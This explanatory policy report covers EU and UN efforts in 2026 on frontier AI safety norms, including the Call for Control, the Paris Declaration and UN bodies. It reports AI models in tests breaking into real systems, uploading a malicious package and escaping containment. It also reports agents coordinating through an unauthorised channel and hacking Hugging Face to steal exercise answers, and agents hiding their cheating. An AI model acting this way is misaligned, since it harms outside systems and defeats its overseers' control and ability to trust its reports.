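# International norms for frontier AI safety at the EU and the United Nations, and whether they bind

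## Background: the models, the institutions and the events of 2026

In the second half of 2026, European governments, the European Commission and several UN bodies discussed common safety principles for the most capable AI models. Four demands recur: people should keep control of the systems, independent experts should test them, developers should report serious incidents, and an international body should oversee the field. Norway and Finland launched one of the main texts, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models ("the Call"), in September. Nine governments and nine companies signed another, a declaration on AI safety and security ("the Paris Declaration"), on 9 November. An EU law, the AI Act, already applies to companies that offer such models in Europe. How much the newer texts add to that law depends on who issued them and what powers those institutions have.

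### Frontier models, and why governments treat their risks as international

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models existing at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, such as writing software, answering medical questions and translating. No single law defines "frontier model", and a model at the frontier in January may be ordinary by December. The EU's lawmakers needed a category that a regulator could check, so the AI Act instead uses the term *general-purpose AI model with systemic risk*. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The category overlaps with frontier models but does not match them, because more models cross a fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper, while only a few can be at the frontier at any one time.

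Governments have several reasons for treating the risks of these models as international, the most obvious being that the damage can occur far from the developer. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, cites the case in which AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) built by the American company OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. She warned in remarks to the Financial Times that such incidents often cross borders and are likely to recur, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The same newsletter carries an open letter to EU leaders from three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and a number of researchers. They write that AI systems attacked European IT systems during 2026 in loss-of-control incidents, in which people could no longer direct or stop the AI systems.

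Europe also depends on other governments' decisions. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic, another American developer, an export-control directive. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, the company understood it as an order to cut off every non-US national from its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Virkkunen responded with an appeal for cooperation that was partly an appeal for access. She said that Europe was "not a security risk" and that powerful models were "a shared global challenge", China Daily (2026) reported.

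Competition is another reason for an international agreement. A government that slows its own developers may only let a rival take the lead, and each government can cite the other's progress as a reason to continue. An agreement among all of them would remove that excuse, provided each could check what the others were doing.

A *norm* here is a shared standard of conduct that those who accept it are expected to follow, whether or not it is law. A norm is *binding* when it creates a legal duty. A *non-binding norm*, which lawyers also call soft law, is a standard in an official text that creates no legal duty by itself.

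### What each institution can do

Three institutions make EU law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and supervises how governments and companies apply them. It supervises general-purpose AI models directly, through a department called the AI Office, and can demand information and impose fines. The Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the 27 member governments, and the elected European Parliament can amend a proposal, and under the ordinary procedure both must approve it. For treaties, the Council authorises negotiations, the Commission usually conducts them, and the Council concludes the agreement, in most cases after Parliament has consented. A commissioner or minister therefore cannot commit the EU to a global pact just by publicly supporting it.

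The European Council has a similar name but is a separate body. The heads of state or government meet there to set the EU's political direction, but they cannot legislate.

Parliament can also question companies, within limits. IAPP's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* reports that Parliament's internal-market committee asked Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, to testify, and that committee members were annoyed when the company sent someone else.

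All 193 UN member states sit in the General Assembly, with one vote each. The Assembly can create forums and panels and decide the UN's budget, but its resolutions on how states should behave are only recommendations. Six main committees, each including every member state, debate most draft resolutions first. The First Committee, for instance, deals with disarmament and international security. After a committee approves a draft, the full Assembly decides whether to adopt it.

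The UN Security Council's 15 members can adopt decisions that every UN member must carry out, including sanctions. But China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States each hold a veto, so China and the United States, where the leading AI developers are based, could each block any binding decision about them.

### Earlier steps, 2023 and 2024

The texts of 2026 followed several earlier ones, all of them voluntary. In 2023 the G7 countries issued guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI under the Hiroshima Process. That November the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to set limits on the risk they would accept. In September 2024 the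 UN's members adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which they agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI and the annual forum now called the Global Dialogue.

### What moved the subject up the agenda

For most of that time, officials described loss of control as a hypothetical risk. In the summer of 2026, developers began to report actual cases. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks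 recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. The models thus made a human error worse, and both failures matter for policy because an outside inspector could catch a faulty test set-up more easily than a model's tendency to ignore warning signs.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that companies must advance their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The EU responded that companies that want to operate in Europe must prove they meet its safety rules, according to The Jerusalem Post's *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms amid debate over development*.

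On 16 September, four days after Amodei's appeal, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen addressed the same theme in her State of the Union speech to the European Parliament in Strasbourg. The EU Treaties do not require this annual speech, and pledges made in it carry political but not legal weight. It rests on a 2010 agreement between Parliament and the Commission, and it sets out priorities and lets Parliament hold the Commission to account, according to Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026).

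Von der Leyen warned of models that enable hacking "on a level we never thought possible" and of models that improve themselves. She cited the recent incidents and the laboratory heads' own warnings. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) quotes her as saying, "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too." She called the AI Act "a crucial piece" of the answer and promised to work with Canada, the United Kingdom and others on testing models, verifying claims about them and giving early warning. She also said that Europe need not build the frontier technology itself to gain the most from it. This was a marked change from 2025, when the Commission described European AI as essential to the continent's independence.

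The formal pledges were more modest than the rhetoric. The main safety initiative in the European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), the official list of initiatives, is to bring the leading laboratories together and discuss how Europe can support "ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier". This leaves the pacing to the industry, and the list includes no new law on frontier models.

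Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute disliked hearing Amodei's language "copied almost wholesale". Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found it ironic that von der Leyen praised guardrails while her Commission was loosening the EU's digital rules. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which has long pressed for limits on advanced AI, welcomed her directness but wanted clear red lines, independent evaluation, and an answer to what Europe would do about a system that nobody can show to be under human control. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU, despite von der Leyen's* (2026) reported that Members of Parliament were divided too, with sceptics pointing out that most leading developers are based outside Europe. The sceptics are partly right, because although the AI Act reaches foreign companies that sell in the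 EU, the Commission has much less power over a model that its developer keeps for internal use in California.

### From Dublin to the ministers' call

The heads of government held their first in-depth discussion of AI on 13 November, at an informal meeting in Dublin. According to the programme in Xinhua's *EU leaders meet in Dublin to discuss AI, Ukraine peace talks* (2026), Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, was there to speak about Europe's place in the industry, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton was there to speak about safety, cybersecurity and jobs.

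Competitiveness dominated the meeting. António Costa, the president of the European Council, had listed it first when he announced the agenda, ahead of "international cooperation on AI governance", as The Brussels Times' *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* (2026) quoted him. Von der Leyen said she expected seven planned "gigafactories", large computing centres for developing AI models, to mobilise about €30 billion, and that Europe would need at least €500 billion for its wider technological independence. On safety, Costa stressed supervision and international cooperation and said that the EU would return to the issue in February 2027, as Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported. The leaders postponed the question of what Europe should ask of other countries.

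On 1 December, Politico reported that EU ministers had called for a global agreement on AI safety, prompted by new warnings from Amodei and by Anthropic's disclosure of theoretical weaknesses in encryption. Charter 97's *В ЕС предложили заключить глобальное соглашение о безопасности ИИ* (2026), a Russian-language summary of the report, gives the ministers' differing views. Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, wanted the EU to take a single position and initiate an international agreement; in October his government had proposed letting independent experts into frontier laboratories to assess their work. France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, urged Europe to take a more active part in writing international rules. Liisa-Ly Pakosta of Estonia focused on propaganda and autonomous weapons. Dariusz Standerski of Poland said legislation would not be enough without investment and automatic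 defences against cyberattack. These statements to a newspaper show support for a pact in several capitals, but the ministers had not yet agreed on what it should cover, and a formal mandate to negotiate would require a Council decision.

### Where the EU, the United States and China stand

The EU has binding rules at home and is pursuing a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN. The US administration relies mainly on voluntary pledges from US companies, and American officials argue that slowing down could give China an advantage. China has favoured setting global rules through the UN and in 2025 proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. At home, it requires developers to register many public AI services with the state.

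Brussels had not won over President Trump by late November. According to the Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, Brussels hoped for a better reception after the midterm elections, in which the Democrats took both chambers of Congress, but von der Leyen said that progress would take time.

### Timeline, July to December 2026

- **July:** The month the General Assembly had set for the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva.
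- **15 July:** The AI Office publishes the findings of more than 100 experts on Europe's competitiveness, sovereignty and security in frontier AI, in the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness, sovereignty and* (2026).
- **30 July to 9 September:** Anthropic discloses four break-ins by its models during tests.
- **2 August:** The Commission's power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models takes effect.
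- **12 September:** Amodei calls for a slowdown.
- **16 September:** Von der Leyen gives her State of the Union address.
- **22 September:** The Dutch government publishes the Call with the backing of 21 countries' leaders and the Commission, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.
- **24 September:** Costa asks the General Assembly for a global system of AI governance under the UN, as reported by Κωστάκη (2026), in *Κόστα*.
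- **14 October:** Ireland hosts an International AI Summit in Dublin, a separate event from the leaders' meeting a month later, listed in the Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU's *International AI Summit*.
- **3 November:** The Democrats win both chambers of the US Congress.
- **9 November:** Nine governments and nine companies sign the Paris Declaration.
- **13 November:** EU leaders discuss AI in Dublin.
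- **23 November:** A UN Special Summit on AI Safety meets in Bridgetown, Barbados; Finland's minister Lulu Ranne says that it heeded the Call, in Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*.
- **By 24 November:** The Commission asks OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their safety incidents.
- **1 December:** EU ministers call for a global pact on AI safety.

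## The Call and the Paris Declaration: who signed what

In the Call, national leaders told companies, governments and the UN's members what to do, but no company had agreed to any of it. Seven weeks later, nine companies and nine governments signed the Paris Declaration. In it, the companies promised to do what the Call had demanded of them, though many of their promises came with conditions.

### How the Call came about

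On 16 September, the day of von der Leyen's speech, the Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre compared AI with the arms trade. He told the news agency NTB that the government would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) carried the interview and reported that Støre was in close contact with colleagues abroad and ready to discuss AI at the UN General Assembly.

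Five days later, on 21 September, Støre and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, published the Call, timing it for the UN's high-level week, when heads of government gather in New York. The original, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), would fit on one page. After a few lines on the promise of AI and the recent break-ins, the leaders set out two principles. AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", and its development and use must respect international law.

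The leaders also call on companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by qualified outsiders with enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations, such as the EU, to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They ask UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an international institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds, or levels of ability that require a response. The Call does not specify any thresholds.

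The two founders went further than the Call in their own press release, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Støre said that the most advanced models must develop at a speed that lets people keep control of them. The Call contains a warning about the pace of development but no request to slow it. Stubb urged UN members to act so that international bodies with these powers would exist, whereas the leaders jointly asked them only to explore the idea.

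In the Call, the leaders ask companies to put mandatory tests into their own protocols. They do not ask any government to make testing compulsory by law. A company can therefore meet the request by writing a compulsory test into its own rulebook, even if it keeps the power to rewrite that rulebook. News coverage nevertheless emphasized the mandatory testing, and Stanciuc, reporting on the Dutch government's publication of the Call, listed it among three "requirements".

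### The Call's signatories

Counts of the Call's backers vary, partly because people count different things. The launch list has 22 names but represents 20 countries and the European Commission, because two of the names are Finnish (Stubb and Prime Minister Petteri Orpo) and one is von der Leyen. By the next day, 22 September, when the Dutch government published its version, the total was 21 countries and the Commission. This is the later of the two official counts, and the leaders left the text open for others to join.

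Only eight of the EU's 27 governments were on the launch list: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. Iceland, Moldova, Norway and Türkiye also signed, as did Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Most countries signed through a president or head of government, but Bahrain, Türkiye and the Emirates signed through their foreign ministers.

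The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign. Le Monde Informatique put France's absence in the headline of its article *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in the same week that he wanted to broker a separate global AI agreement during the UK's coming G20 presidency.

### The Paris Declaration and its two names

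President Emmanuel Macron hosted the November meeting at the Élysée Palace on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 people took part, in Paris or by video, including Altman, Amodei and Microsoft president Brad Smith. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also took part, but the United States did not sign, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

The French presidency (Élysée) published the declaration as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Government of the Netherlands published the same text a day later as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), and the Prime Minister of Canada published it as the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The "Paris Call" is a different document from the Call of September, which the Paris signatories cite as one of several earlier efforts that laid the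 groundwork for theirs.

The lists of signatories differ. The Canadian prime minister's office gave the first list as six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil-society bodies (LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French think tank Ifri). Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* reports that the declaration was open to new signatories and that the list would be updated.

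The Dutch list of 10 November adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, which makes nine governments. It has nine companies:

- Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, from the United States
- Mistral AI, from France
- Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform
- Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models for business
- Black Forest Labs, a German maker of image generators
- Domyn, an Italian developer
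- Synthesia, a British company that makes AI video

The Dutch list omits Sakana AI, a Japanese company on the first list, without explanation. It also omits the four civil-society bodies, although the declaration contains promises on behalf of "researchers".

Several of the largest developers did not sign, including Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, although Musk and Hassabis of Google DeepMind had both backed Amodei's appeal. No Chinese developer signed either. Most of the nine signatories do not build frontier models, so the promises about those models matter mainly for OpenAI and Anthropic.

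Von der Leyen signed the Call on behalf of the Commission, but neither the Commission nor the EU as a whole signed the Paris Declaration. Finland, France and the Netherlands were the only EU governments to sign it. Germany and Spain signed the Call but not the declaration. The five countries that signed both are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway.

### What the Paris signatories promised

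The declaration has three "strategic commitments". Policy makers, researchers and developers commit to establishing a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They accept that everyone in the AI industry is responsible and accountable according to their role. They also commit to sharing information, reporting incidents and setting up early-warning systems.

The strength of each commitment depends on its verbs. A signatory that "commits to" an action makes a promise that others can later check, while one that "recognizes" or "acknowledges" something only agrees with a statement. The table lists the main clauses of both texts, with the words that express the obligation. This wording does not settle whether the texts have legal force.

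| Text | Who is to act | Subject | Key words | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call | Nobody named | Human control; respect for international law | "must" | Firm principle, but nobody is responsible for it |
| Call | Companies | Safety protocols, testing before release, independent evaluation | "call for" | Firm demand on companies that had not signed |
| Call | Governments and regional organisations | Common standards, shared incident reports, access for all regions | "call for" | Firm request, partly to the signatories themselves |
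| Call | UN member states | International institution | "explore creating" | Request to study an idea |
| Paris | Policy makers, researchers, developers | Common evaluation framework | "are committed to establishing" | Promise without a date |
| Paris | All signatories | Publishing evaluation findings | "agree to publish" | Promise, limited to "non-sensitive" findings |
| Paris | All signatories | Following official safety standards | "commit to ensure strict compliance" | Firm promise, where such standards exist |
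| Paris | Policy makers | Legal responsibility for large-scale damage | "recognize the need" | Agreement in principle |
| Paris | Developers | Disclosing capabilities, limitations and known risks | "commit to disclose" | Firm promise |
| Paris | Developers | Independent evaluation | "where appropriate … support" | Promise with several conditions |
| Paris | Developers | Means of shutting models down | "commit to implement" | Firm promise, for operations they control |
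| Paris | Developers | Removal of safeguards by others | "acknowledge the risk" | Agreement in principle |
| Paris | Developers | Internal monitoring and testing | "recognize the importance" | Agreement in principle |
| Paris | Developers | Governance with independent oversight | "committed to working on" | Promise of effort |
| Paris | All signatories | Stronger incident reporting | "recognize the value" | Agreement in principle |
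| Paris | All signatories | Cooperation mechanism for incidents | "exploring whether" | Request to study an idea |
| Paris | Policy makers | Confidential channels for whistleblowers | "commit to offer" | Firm promise |

Press summaries can differ from the Call's own wording. Stanciuc's September report, for example, says that companies "should" introduce safety measures and that UN members should "consider" a new body. Neither "should" nor "consider" appears in the Call or the Paris Declaration.

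The Paris Declaration uses its strongest verb to promise "strict compliance" with safety standards, but how much this demands depends on the standards. "Competent national authorities" must have established or recognised them, so a developer in a country without such standards has nothing to comply with. Read literally, "national authorities" also excludes the AI Office, which is an EU authority. The drafters may have overlooked this because the EU was not a signatory.

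The clause on independent evaluation has the most caveats. Developers will support evaluation by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets outsiders test its models can carry on as before, and one that doesn't can argue that the clause requires only what it already does.

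In the heading on incidents, policy makers, researchers and developers "are committed to" information sharing, reporting and early warning. In the detailed clause beneath it, they only recognise the value of strengthening existing arrangements and of finding out whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The clause is broad, though. It covers serious cyber incidents, failures of control over AI and early signs of serious harm, and it covers sharing between companies as well as with governments.

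### What changed between September and November

The main gain was that OpenAI and Anthropic gave their consent. In September, governments wanted the two companies to accept outside evaluation. In November, both signed a text on it and a promise to disclose the known risks of their models. A regulator or journalist can now cite the companies' own words against them, which was impossible when governments had only made a demand.

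The shutdown promise is also new, and it closes a gap in the Call. Developers undertake to build mechanisms that can restrict, pause or shut down a model, "including during training and internal use". The Call asked for testing before deployment, which would not cover models that are never released, and developers keep some of the most capable models for themselves. However, the promise extends only to operations within the developer's control. It would not help once others had copied a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and were running it on their own machines.

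The Paris Declaration also covers subjects that the Call omits. Governments promised whistleblowers a safe way to raise concerns about systemic risks. All the signatories agreed to create a public repository of evaluation material, which could include testing protocols and results. The declaration addresses open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the risk of abliteration, a technique for editing a model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. The developers acknowledged both the benefits and the danger of open-weight models but promised no action on them.

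However, the Paris Declaration drops several of the Call's clearest demands. It does not make testing "mandatory" or require that evaluators have "sufficient access". It has no capability thresholds and no equivalent of the Call's sentence on human control. It lists loss of control among the risks that the signatories' evaluations should address, but as a research priority rather than a rule. Instead of an international institution that could set standards and enable verification, the signatories offer to explore a mechanism for cooperation on incidents.

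The Paris Declaration also weakens the Call's provision for poorer countries. In September, the Call asked governments to "ensure" that all regions have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation. The Declaration recognises the role that existing networks "can play" in making evaluation methods more accessible. Kenya and South Africa signed the Call but not the Declaration, whose only African signatory is Sierra Leone.

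CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the Paris text lacks enforcement power. Stanciuc pointed out that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. In Seoul in 2024, companies had promised to set limits of their own, and Paris was a chance to agree on common ones. The declaration also has no deadlines and no procedure for checking whether signatories keep their promises.

The published texts do not show who asked for the softer wording. Companies have an obvious reason to add conditions to their own promises, while governments can demand a great deal from companies that are not taking part. Accepting softer wording to get the signatures of two frontier developers was probably still worthwhile, because a conditional promise from OpenAI is more useful to governments than an unconditional demand that OpenAI had never accepted. The loss of the international institution is harder to justify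 on those grounds, because that proposal was for UN member states to take up and did not need the companies' consent.

### The advice to the Commission

On 16 November, a week after the Paris meeting, two of the Commission's advisory bodies took a firmer position in a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. The statement came from the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which gives the Commission independent advice on ethics, and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors. The Commission does not have to follow the advice.

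The advisers agree with both texts on the need for independent evaluation, incident reporting and international cooperation, but they go further on the law. They think traditional guard rails no longer suffice, and that the EU should enforce the AI Act effectively, avoid compromising existing legislation and keep updating its rules as the technology advances. The warning about existing legislation applies to the Commission itself, which was loosening the EU's digital rules at the time. The Call asks governments for common standards but not for new laws. The Paris Declaration calls for a "predictable regulatory framework" without describing what should be in it.

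The advisers also address the pace of development, about which neither text makes a demand. They would let lower-risk uses advance more quickly, while uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse would need stronger testing, human oversight and effective safeguards. This falls short of the general slowdown Amodei had called for, but it gives a regulator a reason to hold back one system and let another through. The advisers call safety and security "absolute prerequisites" for both developing and deploying AI.

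The advisers' other major recommendation is that Europe develop its own experts and testing infrastructure, so that it can evaluate AI systems independently of the companies and non-European actors that develop them. European regulators would then rely less on what developers choose to tell them. Under the Paris Declaration, outside evaluation depends on the support of developers, who give it where they find it appropriate. The advisers also want Europe to learn from near misses as well as failures.

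## What the United Nations has adopted and discussed

The Call's signatories asked UN members to build on existing mechanisms, most of which are very new. Between March 2024 and August 2025, the General Assembly adopted several texts on AI by consensus, meaning no state asked for a vote. The three most important for safety are Resolution 78/265, the Global Digital Compact and Resolution 79/325. Governments have since voted on several AI questions, and the latest vote was close.

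| Date | Decision | For–against–abstaining | Covers military AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Resolution 78/265, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | No vote | No |
| September 2024 | Global Digital Compact | No vote | No |
| August 2025 | Resolution 79/325, creating the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue | No vote | No |
| Late 2025 | First Committee draft on military AI | 166–5–5 | Yes |
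| Late 2025 | First Committee draft on AI in nuclear command systems | 115–8–44 | Yes |
| February 2026 | Appointment of the Scientific Panel's 40 members | 117–2–2 | No |
| November 2026 | Second Committee draft on AI governance, introduced by Russia | 79–57–47 | No |

### The General Assembly's texts

The United States led the work on Resolution 78/265 under President Joe Biden. More than 120 countries backed it, including China, and its contents mirrored Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, according to Defense One's *UN adopts resolution to keep AI 'safe, secure and trustworthy'* (2024). The Assembly's firmest request is that states and other users "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law, as quoted in eTrade for all's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*.

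The Assembly also encouraged governments to promote testing and risk assessment before an AI system is used, and to support ways for users and outsiders to report vulnerabilities and incidents. Testing and incident reporting, two of the four demands of 2026, were therefore already in a UN text that the United States and China had both accepted. But the 2024 text is much weaker than the 2026 demands. Delegates did not ask for testers independent of the developer. They wrote about AI in general and did not specifically address the most capable models or loss of control. They also described AI governance as "an evolving area" that needed further discussion, the Jersey Evening Post reported.

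Six months later, in the Global Digital Compact, the UN's members agreed on principles for digital policy, from internet access to data. On AI, they favoured governance in proportion to risk, called for transparency and human oversight, and asked standards bodies to develop compatible standards that protect safety and human rights. The Compact is an annex to a larger agreement, the Pact for the Future. Russia tried to amend the Pact at the last moment to keep the UN out of states' domestic affairs, but the Assembly refused to consider the amendment and then adopted the Pact, including the Compact, without a vote.

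The Compact's most concrete promises on AI were the scientific panel and the annual forum. Diplomats needed most of another year to agree on how the two would work. Negotiations began in January 2025 and had reached a third revised draft by 24 June, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* reports that the Assembly adopted the final text by consensus on 26 August as Resolution 79/325.

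Resolution 79/325 set up one body to assess evidence and another, the Dialogue, to hold discussions, but it contains no safety rules. It listed the development of safe, secure and trustworthy AI among the topics the Dialogue could take up, alongside human rights, human oversight, open-source software and the needs of developing countries. The UN press release *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* gives the purpose of the two bodies as promoting sustainable development and bridging digital divides. Safety is not the main subject for many member states.

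None of the three texts covers military AI. In the Pact for the Future, states dealt with it in a separate chapter on peace and security, and negotiators added wording to the June draft of Resolution 79/325 that explicitly limits it to non-military AI. The First Committee handles military AI, and in 2025 it approved one draft resolution on the subject in general and another on the risks of putting AI into the systems that command nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, counts the Secretary-General's first report on military AI as another step that year, but judges that many of the UN's conversations on AI and security are still exploratory.

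This division of labour suits the UN's committees better than it suits frontier models, because a single model can find weaknesses in both a bank's software and an army's. A test of its hacking ability is relevant to both. Delegates to the Global Dialogue can discuss the civilian risks and delegates to the First Committee the military ones, but neither group has a mandate to consider everything the model can do.

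### The Scientific Panel

The UN Scientific Panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity for three years. They synthesise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and may inform policy but not prescribe it. Secretary-General António Guterres said the Panel would let all states take part on an equal footing, whatever their technological capacity.

The Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Assembly appointed the members on 12 February 2026 over strong American objections. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence*. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China. Six months earlier, the United States had let the resolution creating the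 Panel pass without a vote.

In September the Panel discussed the summer's most serious incident in a brief on AI agents and misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend). According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the brief described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board, and hacked Hugging Face. The coordination makes the case more worrying than a single model escaping, because a developer that tests its agents one at a time could miss a failure that arises only when many of them work together.

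Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reported that Hugging Face had reconstructed the attack itself and counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. The Panel benefited because the victim was willing to publish. Its members cannot demand a company's logs, so if agents misbehave only inside their developer's systems, the Panel will usually learn no more than the developer chooses to release.

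### The first Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, co-chaired it. According to The Stack, Guterres opened the meeting by warning that people alive today might be the last who can decide how humanity lives alongside machines. He named "killer robots" as his chief concern, although military AI is outside the Dialogue's mandate.

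The themes the UN proposed beforehand included the social and economic effects of AI, the gap between countries that have computing power and skills and those that do not, and safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The UN's official page for the event, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, describes it as a place to discuss cooperation and exchange lessons. The Geneva meeting could not produce a negotiated agreement. Under Resolution 79/325, the co-chairs summarise the discussion, and their summary does not commit the governments that took part. As one step towards agreement, the co-chairs are also to consult governments on common understandings about priorities. Those would feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, due in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027.

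Legal scholars Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns found a split over human rights in the statements that delegations submitted (*Dialogue as Governance*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly called for human-centric AI grounded in international human rights law. The Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Nor did Türkiye, Japan or a group of states that promotes AI capacity-building.

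Japan and Uruguay are on opposite sides, so this is not simply a split between rich democracies and everyone else. A missing phrase is also weak evidence of opposition. Delegations have only a few minutes to speak and use them for their priorities, and Japan and Türkiye had both joined the consensus on Resolution 78/265, which has strong language on human rights. The statements are therefore better evidence of governments' priorities than of what they would refuse to sign.

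The three authors were blunter about safety, writing that many delegations wanted some coordination of rules but said very little about which forum should keep AI from threatening peace or security. They thought real commitments were most likely on another theme, universal access to AI technology together with the capacity to govern it. That may disappoint governments that want safety rules first, but it also gives them something to bargain with, because a country with no frontier developer has little to gain from a testing regime unless it comes with access, training or equipment.

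The timing of the Dialogue's first session limited its value for frontier safety, because delegates finished on 7 July, two days before OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face. The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027.

### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

At the General Assembly's annual General Debate in September, 128 of 194 delegations spoke about AI, up from five four years earlier. The Assembly's president said that more delegations raised AI than raised climate change or human rights (Xinhua, *UN General Assembly concludes general debate*, 2026).

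The Security Council's meeting on 23 September 2026 was its first to deal specifically with the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France, which held the Council's monthly presidency, called the meeting, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. Britain had convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Members had also met informally, most recently on 2 September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*.

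Barrot set out the reasons a month later in the essay *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026). He wrote that the summer's accidents happened even though OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to secure their models better. In July, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the exercise they had been set. Barrot added that it would be naive to assume governments knew about every such incident. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister had disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics, which supports Barrot's point.

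The meeting was a ministerial-level briefing, a formal session where invited speakers and Council members make statements. Four outsiders spoke: Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN Scientific Panel, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face.

Bengio described agents that had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide cheating. He told ambassadors that many people suspected the companies' warnings were a marketing stunt, but that independent experts had confirmed the behaviour. He also rejected the companies' argument that competition forces them to hurry. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he said, as quoted in Stanciuc's report. Bengio wanted governments to license frontier AI. He also proposed a common definition of an AI incident, a shared reporting system, and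 international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

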